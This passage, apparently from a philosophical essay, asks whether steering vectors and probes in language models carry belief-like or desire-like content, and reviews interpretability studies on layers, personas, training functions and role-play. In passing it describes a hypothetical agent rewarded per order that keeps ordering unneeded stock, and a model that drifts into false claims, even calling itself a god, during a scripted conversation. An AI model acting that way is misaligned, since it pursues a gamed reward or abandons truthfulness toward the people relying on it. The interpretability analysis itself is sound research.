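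*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the opposite conversion. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way of building a probe, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance within each class. The probe and the mean difference point the same way if each class forms a round cloud of activations of the same size, but in general they don't. Braun illustrates a case where they differ with two long, slanting clouds that overlap heavily along the mean difference, though a linear classifier can separate them quite well. The two-number network behaves like this when the noise varies much more than the signal.

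A pattern shows how a signal appears in the data, which doesn't guarantee that later layers respond to it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for an inner product better suited to the network itself. A language model has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores a token by taking the dot product of that vector with the final activation. A difference between output vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", therefore acts as a probe. Two concepts are causally separable, roughly, if either can change without the other, as the gender of a word and its language can. The causal inner product is one that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. In the version that *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses, it amounts to

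⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΣ⁻¹b,

where Σ is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Multiplying a concept's output-side vector by Σ⁻¹ then gives a displacement that should change the concept.

This gives the conversion a motive that the plain dot product lacks, but it may not be the last word. In a later paper, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe's weights to an activation a "basic type mismatch". They also criticise the causal inner product for tracking differences between tokens' scores, because those differences can stay the same while the tokens' probabilities change a lot. Their own method, dual steering, moves the activation in small steps. Each step u is the solution of

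C u = εw,

where w is the probe, ε is a small number, and C is the covariance of the output vectors weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. Since those probabilities depend on the text, the displacement that goes with a given probe is different in different contexts, and it changes as steering proceeds.

The experiments suggest that this matters in practice. Park and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, a sentence ending "to build and" and tried to change its continuation from verbs such as "maintain" to forms such as "maintains". Adding the probe's weights directly also moved a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to", whereas dual steering moved it from one form of the verb to the other. Across the concepts they tried, dual steering changed unrelated probabilities less. Ordinary addition often did well too when the vector was a difference between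 average activations. The two-number network would lead us to expect this, since such a difference is already a displacement. All these results are for the final activation, and Park and colleagues leave open how far they apply to the middle layers, where researchers usually steer.

These findings complicate the idea of a single vector with both fits. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector, for example, is a probe that they also used as a displacement, and treating the two as the same vector relies on the dot product. But the network could still have a single state, a coordinate that the probe measures and the displacement changes.

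"Raising the coordinate" can therefore describe many different interventions. In the two-number network, adding (1, 0) and adding (0.5, −0.5) both raise the probe's score by 1, but the first leaves the later layer's reading unchanged and the second lowers it by 0.5. If a test of direction of fit requires raising a coordinate, it should do so in roughly the way that changes in the inputs do, and a mean difference is usually a better guide to that than a probe's weights.

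### The same direction at another layer

Yao and colleagues argue that matching numbers are not enough to make directions at two layers the same, and that moving a direction from one layer to another requires an explicit map. On their view, (0.6, 0, 0.8) may be a different direction at layer 10 than at layer 18, even though every layer adds to the same residual stream.

The network's own computation provides a natural one. For small changes, a displacement v at layer 10 becomes approximately Jv at layer 18, where the matrix J records how each number in the later activation responds to each number in the earlier one. A probe w at layer 18 corresponds to Jᵀw at layer 10, because

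w · (Jv) = (Jᵀw) · v.

Displacements travel forwards through the network and probes travel backwards. If the layers in between only pass the relevant part of the activation along, J leaves the vector almost unchanged, and we can reasonably speak of the same coordinate at both layers. If they change that part, J may turn the vector in another direction, which may vary with the input. Nina Panickssery and colleagues introduced the mean-difference steering method that Braun studies. Braun reports that they found a vector loses much of its effect when applied far from the layer it came from.

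A vector's direction of fit could change between layers even if its values stay the same. For example, one layer might use the vector to record that a file is missing, and another might use it to prepare to create the file.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested the common assumption that the best layer for reading a concept is also the best for steering with it, using emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Probes trained on sound or images and then applied to text were most accurate at layer 27. To steer towards joy, they calculated a vector for each layer from the difference between joyful and neutral activations, removed the two main axes of variation in the data, and added the result, scaled to 12 per cent of the activation's length. A separate classifier then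 estimated the probability that the model's text expressed joy.

| Layers steered | Rise in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 18 | 0.15 | −0.004 to 0.31 | −0.07 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.55 | 0.39 to 0.69 | −0.10 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap between reading and steering. However, it compares steering at one layer with steering at four, so the number of layers differs as well as their position. They reply that position matters more than number, because steering at layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of steering at layer 27. But the interval for layer 18 just includes zero and overlaps the one for layer 27, and a ratio is not very informative when the smaller effect may be zero. In absolute terms, moving from layer 27 to layer 18 added 0.13 to the rise in joy, and steering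 at three more layers added another 0.40.

Better evidence about position comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers steered at each of the 28 layers in turn, with five random seeds. The effect on joy peaked at 0.19, at layer 18, and was close to zero in the last three layers. The researchers had said in advance that they would count reading and steering as dissociated if the correlation between them across layers was below 0.30 or if their peaks were at least five layers apart. The peaks were seven or nine layers apart, depending on the strength of steering, which met the second criterion. The correlations were 0.45 and 0.36, which did not meet the first, and layers that were better for reading tended to be somewhat better for steering.

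Probing and steering also peaked at different layers in the other two models. In Phi-4-Multimodal, probing peaked at layer 25 and steering at layer 15, and in MiniCPM-o-4.5, probing peaked at layer 10 and steering at layer 19. But steering MiniCPM towards joy at four layers together raised joy by only 0.02, with an interval that included zero, so there may have been little effect to locate.

The weak result at layer 27 is less surprising given that it is Qwen's last layer, followed only by the conversion into probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that a word for the target emotion typically entered the model's top 50 candidates at layer 23, and they suggest that by layer 27 the choice of word is too settled to change. A coordinate there could record the emotion in the input very accurately, and a probe could read it, but no later layer could use it. On a functional account, it would therefore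 be a poor candidate for either direction of fit.

The study shows that a claim about a direction's fit should name the layer, and that the layer with the most accurate probe may be a bad place to look for whatever uses the information. It doesn't show that the same direction can be read at one layer and used at another, because the steering vectors were calculated separately at each layer and were not the probes' vectors.

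### When the representation is curved

So far, the coordinate has been a position along a straight line, but some quantities don't seem to be represented that way. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation, or spread, at 100, the activations lay along a smooth curve.

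They then moved activations for a mean of 300 halfway along a straight line towards those for 700. The model's predictions centred on 500 but were far too spread out. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to 100. A straight path can fail because it leaves the curve. On a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), for example, the midpoint of the arc is (0.71, 0.71), but the midpoint of the straight line is (0.5, 0.5), which isn't on the arc. If the model's estimates of the mean and the spread are beliefs, straight-line steering gave it a false belief about the spread as a side effect of changing its belief about the mean.

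Reading the mean also depended on where it lay on the curve. Probes could identify the mean at every layer, with accuracy rising from 0.87 at the first to 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 became less accurate when applied to pairs of values further along the curve. The directions that best distinguished neighbouring values turned gradually as the mean increased, and interpolating between the probes for 300 and 400 gave an estimate of the probe for 350. Sarfati and colleagues also stress that the curve on which the activations lie differs from the set of directions useful for reading them, which is again the difference between displacements and probes.

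This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to say that *the* direction for some quantity has a fit, since there may be no single direction for it. Yao and colleagues mention a simpler case, in which a network represents days of the week or months of the year as a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so one direction is not enough to describe it.

The difficulty seems to be more with the word "direction" than with fit. Readings on a round thermometer dial are true or false in the same way as readings on a straight glass tube. Likewise, if a network's estimate of the mean is a position on a curve, that position can be what ought to match the world. "Coordinate" would then mean distance along the curve, and a straight vector would reasonably approximate a short stretch of it.

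Curvature makes steering results harder to interpret. An activation off the curve may not correspond to any value of the quantity, and later layers receive an input unlike any in training. Braun lists this as one possible reason why strong steering makes a model's text worse. A change in behaviour after a large push along a straight line could therefore come from a state with no content, rather than one with false content.

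It is unclear how often this happens. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that a single straight direction is often inadequate for a model's beliefs, but their main evidence comes from one numerical task, in which the quantity varies continuously. A contrast with only two values, such as true and false, may need only two clusters of activations with a straight line between them. Steering from one cluster to the other could then work well even if the points halfway between them represented nothing.

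## Which mind and which world

When someone believes there is beer in the fridge, it is clear whose belief it is and which fridge it is about. For a state in a language model, there are several possible answers to whose state it is and which world it is about, and the state's direction of fit can depend on either answer.

Suppose a nurse asks an agent built on a language model to write a notice for patients, and mentions that the clinic has ibuprofen in stock, but a colleague used the last box that morning. The agent can also order from a supplier. As the network processes the message, a coordinate at one of its layers is high, and we can assume for now that a high value has the content of the sentence "The clinic has ibuprofen in stock."

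### Four candidates for the world

| World | Does the coordinate match it? | If the coordinate is descriptive | If the coordinate is directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts outside | No | It is false | It is unsatisfied, and the network alone can't satisfy it |
| The situation described in the prompt | Yes | It is correct | There is nothing left to do |
| The text about to be written | Not yet settled | It is a forecast of the notice | It is a plan for the notice |
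| An environment reached through tools | No | It is false until a delivery arrives | It is unsatisfied until the agent gets a delivery |

A descriptive coordinate that repeats the nurse's mistake is false if the world is the clinic itself, but correct if the world is the situation described in the prompt. The described situation would be the right standard if the nurse had asked for a short story set in a clinic, since the contents of a real cupboard wouldn't matter. It is hard to see how a coordinate could have world-to-mind fit with respect to the prompt, because the nurse has already written the prompt and the network can't change it.

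The notice is different because the network produces it. If the notice lists ibuprofen as available, the coordinate may have been a correct forecast or an instruction that later processing carried out. If it doesn't, the forecast was wrong or the instruction failed.

The environment that the agent reaches through its tools may include the same cupboard as the facts outside. The agent can use its tools to change it, so a high coordinate and an empty cupboard could mean that the agent has yet to restock. The distinction isn't sharp, since a network without tools might get the cupboard filled by persuading the nurse to order more. But it would be odd to say that any state in a network that only ever answered questions had the function of filling cupboards.

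On a functional account, the relevant world is the one whose match with the state explains why the system succeeds. That world is the message for a system that summarises messages, and the contents of the cupboard for one that tells patients what they can collect. Choosing the relevant world therefore requires some idea of what the system is for.

### The network or the persona

A language model usually writes as some character, called its persona, such as a helpful assistant. Suppose a coordinate is high when the assistant wants the clinic to have ibuprofen. The coordinate could be a desire if the mind in question is the assistant's. It could instead be a belief about what the assistant wants if the mind is the network's and the assistant is a character whose words the network predicts. Similarly, a reader of the early chapters of Jane Austen's *Emma* may believe that Emma wants Harriet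 to marry Mr Elton without sharing that desire.

One coordinate could therefore have mind-to-world fit as a state of the network and world-to-mind fit as a state of the persona. This would not make it a besire, which has both fits for the same mind. Calling it a belief also raises a problem. A reader can be wrong about what Emma wants because Austen decided it. But if the coordinate itself helps determine whether the assistant wants ibuprofen in stock, it is less clear what would make the network's belief false.

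Philosophers have proposed more precise candidates for the mind. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. According to passages quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), a system has a quasi-belief if an interpreter could make sense of its behaviour by crediting it with that belief, whether or not it really has one. Chalmers admits that such states are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them.

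Chalmers prefers to identify the quasi-agent with a thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation's history from the one before. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on a single conversation, wherever the computing takes place. A single instance is a better candidate than the model or the hardware. But a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers rejects the model because it is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. The quasi-agent can't be a piece of hardware either, because one machine may serve many conversations at once and one conversation may move between machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* describes Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which also runs on many machines.

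Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, think that a switch of models replaces one mind with another. Their reason is the way attention works. At each layer, every attention head stores two vectors for each token, a key that indexes the information there and a value that carries it, and later tokens draw on both. In Llama 3 70B, a model with 80 layers and 8 sets of stored keys and values in each, the prediction at token 101 draws on

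8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

such links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. A new model can't use the old model's keys and values, so it has to reread the conversation and compute its own. If the nurse's conversation switched models, the ibuprofen coordinate would not carry over, although the new model might form a similar state from the same words. When the same model merely moves to another server, it also rereads the conversation, but the same weights produce almost exactly the same activations.

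This is a good objection to the thread view if beliefs are internal representations. It is less of a problem for Chalmers's quasi-beliefs, which depend on behaviour and could survive even if all the vectors changed. But because quasi-desires also depend on behaviour, a coordinate could not be one on its own. It could at most help to explain why the thread behaves as though it wanted something.

Beckmann and Butlin don't think that the virtual instance is the only serious candidate. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that can recur and that people can interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. This excludes shallower roles, such as an assistant's impression of Charles Darwin. They then introduce two further views:

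- On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation during which a particular persona is active. If the clinic's assistant turned into a different persona halfway through, a coordinate before the change and an identical one after it would belong to different minds.
- On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a persona's behaviour wherever it appears. The assistant would be one mind across many conversations. If two nurses told it different things about the same cupboard, it would believe both that there was ibuprofen and that there wasn't.

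Beckmann and Butlin compare the contradiction to a person believing different things at different times. They regard the lack of any memory shared between conversations as a more serious problem. The instance-persona view has the opposite problem, because a new persona starts with full access to what the old one believed and intended. Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain, kept his memories, and most people think he was still the same man. Both persona views have the advantage that values tend to be more coherent within a persona than across a whole conversation, since a desire is easier to attribute to something whose wants are fairly stable.

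Some philosophers deny that characters have minds. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) attribute to Jonathan Birch the view that characters are only projections in the user's mind. If so, no coordinate could be a character's desire. If a character's mind instead emerges from the conversation, as their title suggests, a coordinate inside the network might be only part of a desire.

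Two small experiments by Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a coordinate may concern different minds at different tokens. In a conversation where a user gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious, the model's activations drift away from the assistant end of a direction called the assistant axis. In the first experiment, the researchers held the coordinate near that end only while the model was writing. The coordinates at the user's tokens barely changed. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the network uses the axis to model the user while it reads and to set its own persona while it writes.

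If this is correct, the coordinate describes someone else at one token and helps determine the model's own character at another. But the result shows only that the coordinate at the user's tokens doesn't depend much on the persona of the replies. It might reflect the topic or style of the user's messages rather than anything about the user.

In the second experiment, they let the strange conversation run and then edited the stored keys and values at the model's own past tokens, moving them towards the assistant persona. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a language model. The model therefore relies partly on its past activations to determine which persona to continue. This result is consistent with those activations being a record of who has been speaking, an instruction about how to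 continue, or both.

### Where functions could come from

During pretraining, a network predicts each token of existing text from the tokens before it. If it gives the actual next token a probability p, its loss is −ln p, so a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. If the text is an old notice from the clinic, the network gets a lower loss by giving "ibuprofen" a high probability wherever the word occurs, whether or not the notice was true. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that pretraining therefore gives a network the task of producing probable continuations, even though these often happen to be appropriate too.

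After pretraining, developers usually have people or other models rate the network's responses and adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The same paper argues that this can give the network new tasks, including tracking the truth. *The Vector Grounding Problem* also treats this stage as central to connecting a network's states to the world. But a rater who shared the nurse's mistake would rate a false notice highly. Ratings favour truth only as far as raters can recognise it, so a state's function might be to match what raters accept.

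*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that training is enough like natural selection to create functions. Mutations are random and changes to weights are not, but the paper argues that this difference shouldn't matter, because both processes keep what improves performance and so provide a standard for normal and abnormal performance.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that functions come from people's intentions instead of from training. A system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something, and a component has one if it contributes to that in a particular way, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but they wanted durable concrete, so on this account the minerals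 had the function of forming the plates.

In the same way, the ibuprofen coordinate might help a chatbot answer questions by carrying information about the cupboard, or help an ordering agent keep the cupboard full by triggering orders. The first use would give it descriptive content and the second directive content, even if the two systems had the same weights. Since people can say what each system is supposed to do, they can also say when one of its components has failed. Researchers often want to know how a model does the tasks people now use it for, which may differ from those it was trained for.

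The two accounts also disagree about a system with no history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a human being that lightning creates by accident. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it as he learns from feedback. A network created by a similar accident, with weights that then stayed fixed, might never acquire content this way, but it would have deployment functions as soon as someone used it.

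Deployment functions are less helpful when a system does something nobody wanted. Suppose training rewarded an agent for every order it placed, and it now orders ibuprofen even when the cupboard is full. On a training-history account, the coordinate that leads to these orders can have directive content, because states like it were reinforced for getting orders placed. On the deployment account, the coordinate doesn't have the function of producing the extra orders, because they contribute nothing to what the clinic uses the agent for, so it would merely be malfunctioning. That seems the wrong result for a researcher who wants to know what the agent is trying to do, and I think training history is the better guide in such cases.

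### The argument from prediction

People who accept that language models represent things might still deny that they have anything like desires, on the following grounds:

1. Training selected the network for predicting text.
2. A state inside the network helps with prediction by being accurate about the text or about whatever produced it.
3. A state with the function of being accurate has mind-to-world fit.
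4. Therefore, all of the network's contentful states have mind-to-world fit. A state about a goal only describes the goal of some writer or character.

Congdon comes close to this view, arguing that a supposed belief which reverses as soon as someone asks the model to play a villain is better seen as a highly context-dependent prediction. The argument is an example of what *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the etiological strategy, which explains a model's behaviour by other causes to weaken the case for mental states. The paper finds this challenge powerful but not decisive.

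The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. A weather office may exist only to make forecasts, but its staff still give each other instructions, such as to recheck a faulty station. Similarly, an early layer could detect that a text is in French and set a coordinate that causes later layers to raise the probability of French words. The coordinate would help with prediction partly by changing what later layers do. If the next word turned out to be English, the later layers would have carried out the instruction correctly, but the prediction would still have been poor.

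A defender of the argument could answer that the coordinate only describes the text as French, and that later layers are built to act on such descriptions. This raises Butlin's problem about instructions and descriptions of value again, and the fact that the whole system makes predictions doesn't solve it. The reply at least shows that a system's overall task doesn't determine the direction of fit of its parts.

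However, the instruction in this example concerns the network's own next prediction, which is very different from wanting ibuprofen in a cupboard. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) suggests how a network could have something closer to that kind of desire. A network that predicts text can infer the likely author's goals, and when it generates text, its representations of those goals can influence what it writes, much as a person's intentions do. Models that select a rhyme before writing the line are a possible example.

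But influence during generation may not be enough for a directive function. In pretraining, the rest of the document was already written, so nothing the network computed could change it. A representation of the writer's goal was useful because it was accurate, not because it brought the goal about. On a training-history account, the argument from prediction is therefore quite convincing for a network that has only been pretrained, at least for states about anything beyond its own next prediction. On the deployment account, the argument fails even for such a network, because people can use the network to get things done.

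Current models are also trained on outcomes, such as whether the code they write passes its tests. In its simplest form, the difference is in what each kind of training increases:

pretraining: log p(the next token somebody else wrote)

outcome training: r × log p(the text the network wrote)

Here r is the reward, which is positive for good outcomes and negative for bad ones. If an agent earns a reward only when the cupboard ends up full, training can strengthen a state because it led to an order. Training would then have selected the state for bringing something about, and the first premise would no longer be true of all of training. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, Butlin makes a similar distinction in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, arguing that systems trained with rewards (reinforcement learning) are agents and that systems trained on labelled examples are not.

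Outcome training doesn't make every state directive. To order the right amount, an agent also needs accurate information about what is in the cupboard, and the same reward strengthens the states that carry that information. Both kinds of training also change the weights. Similarly, a shopper who keeps coming home with margarine when the list has "butter" on it can learn to read more carefully, without any change in the list's direction of fit.

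The argument from prediction could also hold in a different form. Beckmann and Butlin discuss the persona selection model, the theory that later training mostly makes a network more likely to portray a helpful assistant, which it could already do. Perhaps a network trained on outcomes still only predicts what a successful assistant would do. But even if a state began as a description of that assistant's goals, training may since have kept it because it helps achieve them. Similarly, feathers probably kept animals warm before any of them could fly, and they now also help with flight.

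## Tests for mind-to-world fit

A probe can accurately read a fact from a network's activations even if the network never uses that fact. In the two-number network, for example, the probe (1, −1) read the signal perfectly, while the later layer read only noise. Nothing would go wrong in that network if the signal stopped matching the facts, so there is little reason to say that the signal ought to match them.

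Real networks may use only part of what a probe can find. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, a model picks one of three flights for a user and then learns which one the user preferred, so it can work out how much the user cares about things like price and the number of stops. One version of Gemma-2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an ideal reasoner, which updates its probabilities correctly after every round, and it agreed with that reasoner 84 per cent of the time. Another version, trained on the users' actual choices, agreed with the ideal reasoner 69 per cent of the time.

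Tsvilodub and colleagues then used probes to decode each model's beliefs about the user and worked out which flights those beliefs favoured. The second model's recommendations did not reflect all the information in its beliefs. Neither model's choices came closer to the ideal reasoner's when its decoded beliefs did. But the beliefs had some effect, because copying the first model's beliefs into the second improved the second model's recommendations.

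### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling a representation in a language model belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- accuracy: what a probe reads from the representation is mostly true, at least for claims that the model should be right about;
- coherence: the readings are consistent with each other, so that a model with a high score for "Paris is in France" has a low one for "Paris is not in France", and rewording a claim makes little difference;
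- uniformity: the same way of reading the representation works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers;
- use: the model relies on the representation, in a way that suits a belief, when it determines what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy among their criteria because a model's true beliefs ought to help explain why it performs well. They admit that requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the evidence might be more appealing philosophically, but reasonableness is much harder to test. They also think no single criterion is enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that seemed to detect truth, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth only in the original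 sentences.

These are criteria for belief, which requires more than mind-to-world fit. Accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for that fit. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still has it, because its readings are supposed to match the temperature. A thermostat's setting lacks it, even when it matches the temperature of a well-heated room all day, because the setting is only a target.

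Coherence and uniformity matter even less to fit. A honeybee's dance has descriptive content even though bees presumably have no dance for "there is no nectar in the meadow". A fuel gauge can be wrong about the fuel even though it measures nothing else. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that makes a representation useful to researchers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that domain-specific truth directions steered a model's behaviour much better than general ones. If fit required uniformity, some of the directions that models rely on most would lack fit.

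Use is the most relevant of the four, at least on a functional account, but the qualifier "in a way that suits a belief" matters because changing a desire can also change what a model recommends. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. A researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model recommends the newspaper. Its advice has become worse because the representation has become less accurate. Weakening a desire to stay dry might also lead the model to recommend the newspaper, but that could be a good choice given the weaker desire.

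### Changing the evidence

If someone opens a window on a cold day, the thermometer's reading falls but the thermostat's setting stays the same. Researchers can test a network in a similar way by changing the facts, keeping the wording and the goal the same, and checking whether the activation along the direction changes.

Suppose the clinic's agent has a stock list, and a researcher runs the agent twice with the same request for a notice. The list gives 12 boxes of ibuprofen in one run and none in the other. Both prompts end with the same sentence, and the researcher reads the coordinate at that sentence's last token. If the coordinate has the content that the clinic has ibuprofen, it should be higher in the first run. The final sentence has to be the same in both runs because a probe may respond to particular words, and so does the request, because the coordinate might otherwise be responding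 to what the nurse wants.

The agent can't see into the cupboard, so emptying it without changing the list should make no difference. The researcher therefore has to change the evidence, which also makes it possible to mislead the agent. In a third run, the list shows 12 boxes, and the agent then gets a message that the list is a month old and the cupboard is empty. A belief should first match the misleading list, then change after the message to roughly what it would have been if the list had been right from the start. This adds a second stage to Smith's idea that a belief tends to disappear when its owner perceives otherwise.

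The researcher must also test whether later computation relies on the coordinate. They can keep the list unchanged, shift the activation by the average difference in activation between the two lists, and see whether the notice changes as it would with the other list. If nothing changes, the coordinate may reflect the list without being used later, like the tree rings. As a further control, the researcher can change the entry for paracetamol, which should not change the ibuprofen coordinate.

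Passing all of these tests would be good evidence of mind-to-world fit, but it wouldn't rule out world-to-mind fit as well. An instruction to order ibuprofen would also respond to the list, since an empty cupboard would trigger it.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments closest to this test. The researchers gave models a science question, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight, followed by premises like "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" and a possible answer. A probe then estimated how likely the model took the answer to be. One probe for Llama 2 7B had been trained on answers without premises. Its average estimate was 0.50 when there were no premises, 0.78 after premises that supported the answer, and 0.24 after premises that contradicted it.

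The coordinate therefore moved in the right direction, but it also moved in response to premises that should not have affected it. Premises made of random characters shifted the estimate about as much as relevant premises did, and unrelated premises shifted it about 90 per cent as much. These figures ignore the direction of each shift, so irrelevant premises may have raised some estimates and lowered others, with little effect on average. For a probe trained on answers with premises, irrelevant text had a little over half the effect of relevant text. A later study, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), found that relevant context usually changed truth representations more than random context did.

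Schouten and colleagues also tested reliance by moving the activations for the premises towards falsity in Llama 2 13B. The estimates for answers that the premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. This shows that an answer's position along the direction depends partly on the premises' positions, but it doesn't show that either affects which answer the model gives.

Their results also bear on which world a coordinate should match. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo 7B responded more than the original to whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent as true whatever the prompt asserts, even when it contradicts the model's own assessment.

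### When the coordinate is in error

A high coordinate when the cupboard is empty does not by itself show that the coordinate is wrong. The probe may have misread the activation, or the coordinate may represent something else, such as what the nurse believes. Harding proposes that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this requirement redundant for their purposes, since anything that represents truth can give a claim the wrong truth value. But this assumes that we already know what the coordinate represents. If it represents what most people believe, it may be accurate in exactly the cases where it seems wrong about the world.

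The case for error would be much stronger if the evidence test had shown that the coordinate normally follows the stock, and the agent then told patients to come in for ibuprofen that wasn't there. If lowering the coordinate, without changing the request or the stock, makes the agent write a correct notice, the fault was probably in the coordinate or in whatever set it. If the coordinate was already low and the notice was still wrong, the fault was in how the agent used it, as with the people in prism glasses.

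### Truth during role-play

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, balanced so that "yes" and "no" were right equally often, and gave the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". They trained a probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, using the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". The training questions were general, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

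The first version of the probe scored non-factual answers higher than factual ones after a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included two reversed answers. The probe may have learned to detect which answer was appropriate to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled according to the facts, so that a new probe had to separate truth from appropriate behaviour.

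They then replayed two scripted conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. To summarise the results, they took the factual answer's score minus the non-factual answer's score for each question and added up the differences. If the two scores are 3 and −2, for example, the question contributes 5, and if they become −1 and 2, it contributes −3. The total stayed roughly the same for general questions, but it became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The percentage of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly changed in a similar way:

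| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakras result is the clearer one, because it is more controversial what the right answers about a model's consciousness are.

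The coordinate may have lost its mind-to-world fit during these conversations, so that it was no longer supposed to match anything. It may also have kept its fit and become false, as a person's belief does when someone persuades them of something untrue. Or it may have matched the facts as seen by the character the model was playing, in which case it had mind-to-world fit relative to that role.

A complete loss of fit is unlikely, because general facts were hardly affected. Persuasion doesn't explain the results well either. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the coordinate swung back and forth as each copy spoke, whereas people who have been talked into something don't usually change their minds with every speaker. Science-fiction stories also had much weaker effects than the conversations, so reading strange claims wasn't enough. Lampinen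 and colleagues prefer the role-play explanation, and it seems the most plausible.

They also tried something like the correction in the evidence test. At the end of the chakras conversation, they added an exchange in which the user says that the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. The coordinate moved a long way back towards the facts but did not recover completely. This could happen if the model had revised its beliefs, or if it had only switched from playing a guru to playing a critic.

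If the coordinate is meant to match what a character believes, it still has mind-to-world fit, because it could be wrong about those beliefs. To find out whether it should be judged against the character's beliefs or against reality, a researcher could ask about both in the same context. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) does this with colours. A passage gives an object's real colour and the colour a character believes it to be, and the question determines which one the model should report. After the chakras conversation, a researcher could ask what the guru believes and what is true, and check whether the coordinate matches the guru's view in both cases.

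Role-play doesn't always have such large effects. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. On a truth scale where the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1, the training raised the scores of false claims that the person would have believed by only 0.05. When a user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the models stood by such claims 14.2 per cent of the time, and often backed down while staying in character. They could therefore speak as Darwin while their truth coordinate still mostly followed modern knowledge. Sturgeon and colleagues normally placed each claim in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used the model's own answers. This probably doesn't explain the different results, since placing the claims in the model's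 turn made no significant difference.

It remains unclear whether Gemma relies on the factuality coordinate. Lampinen and colleagues read it after the answer, so they couldn't test whether it affected the answer. They did steer with a separate direction, which they read just before the answer. This steering normally made "yes" more likely, and it still did after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely.

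### An axis for the good and the true

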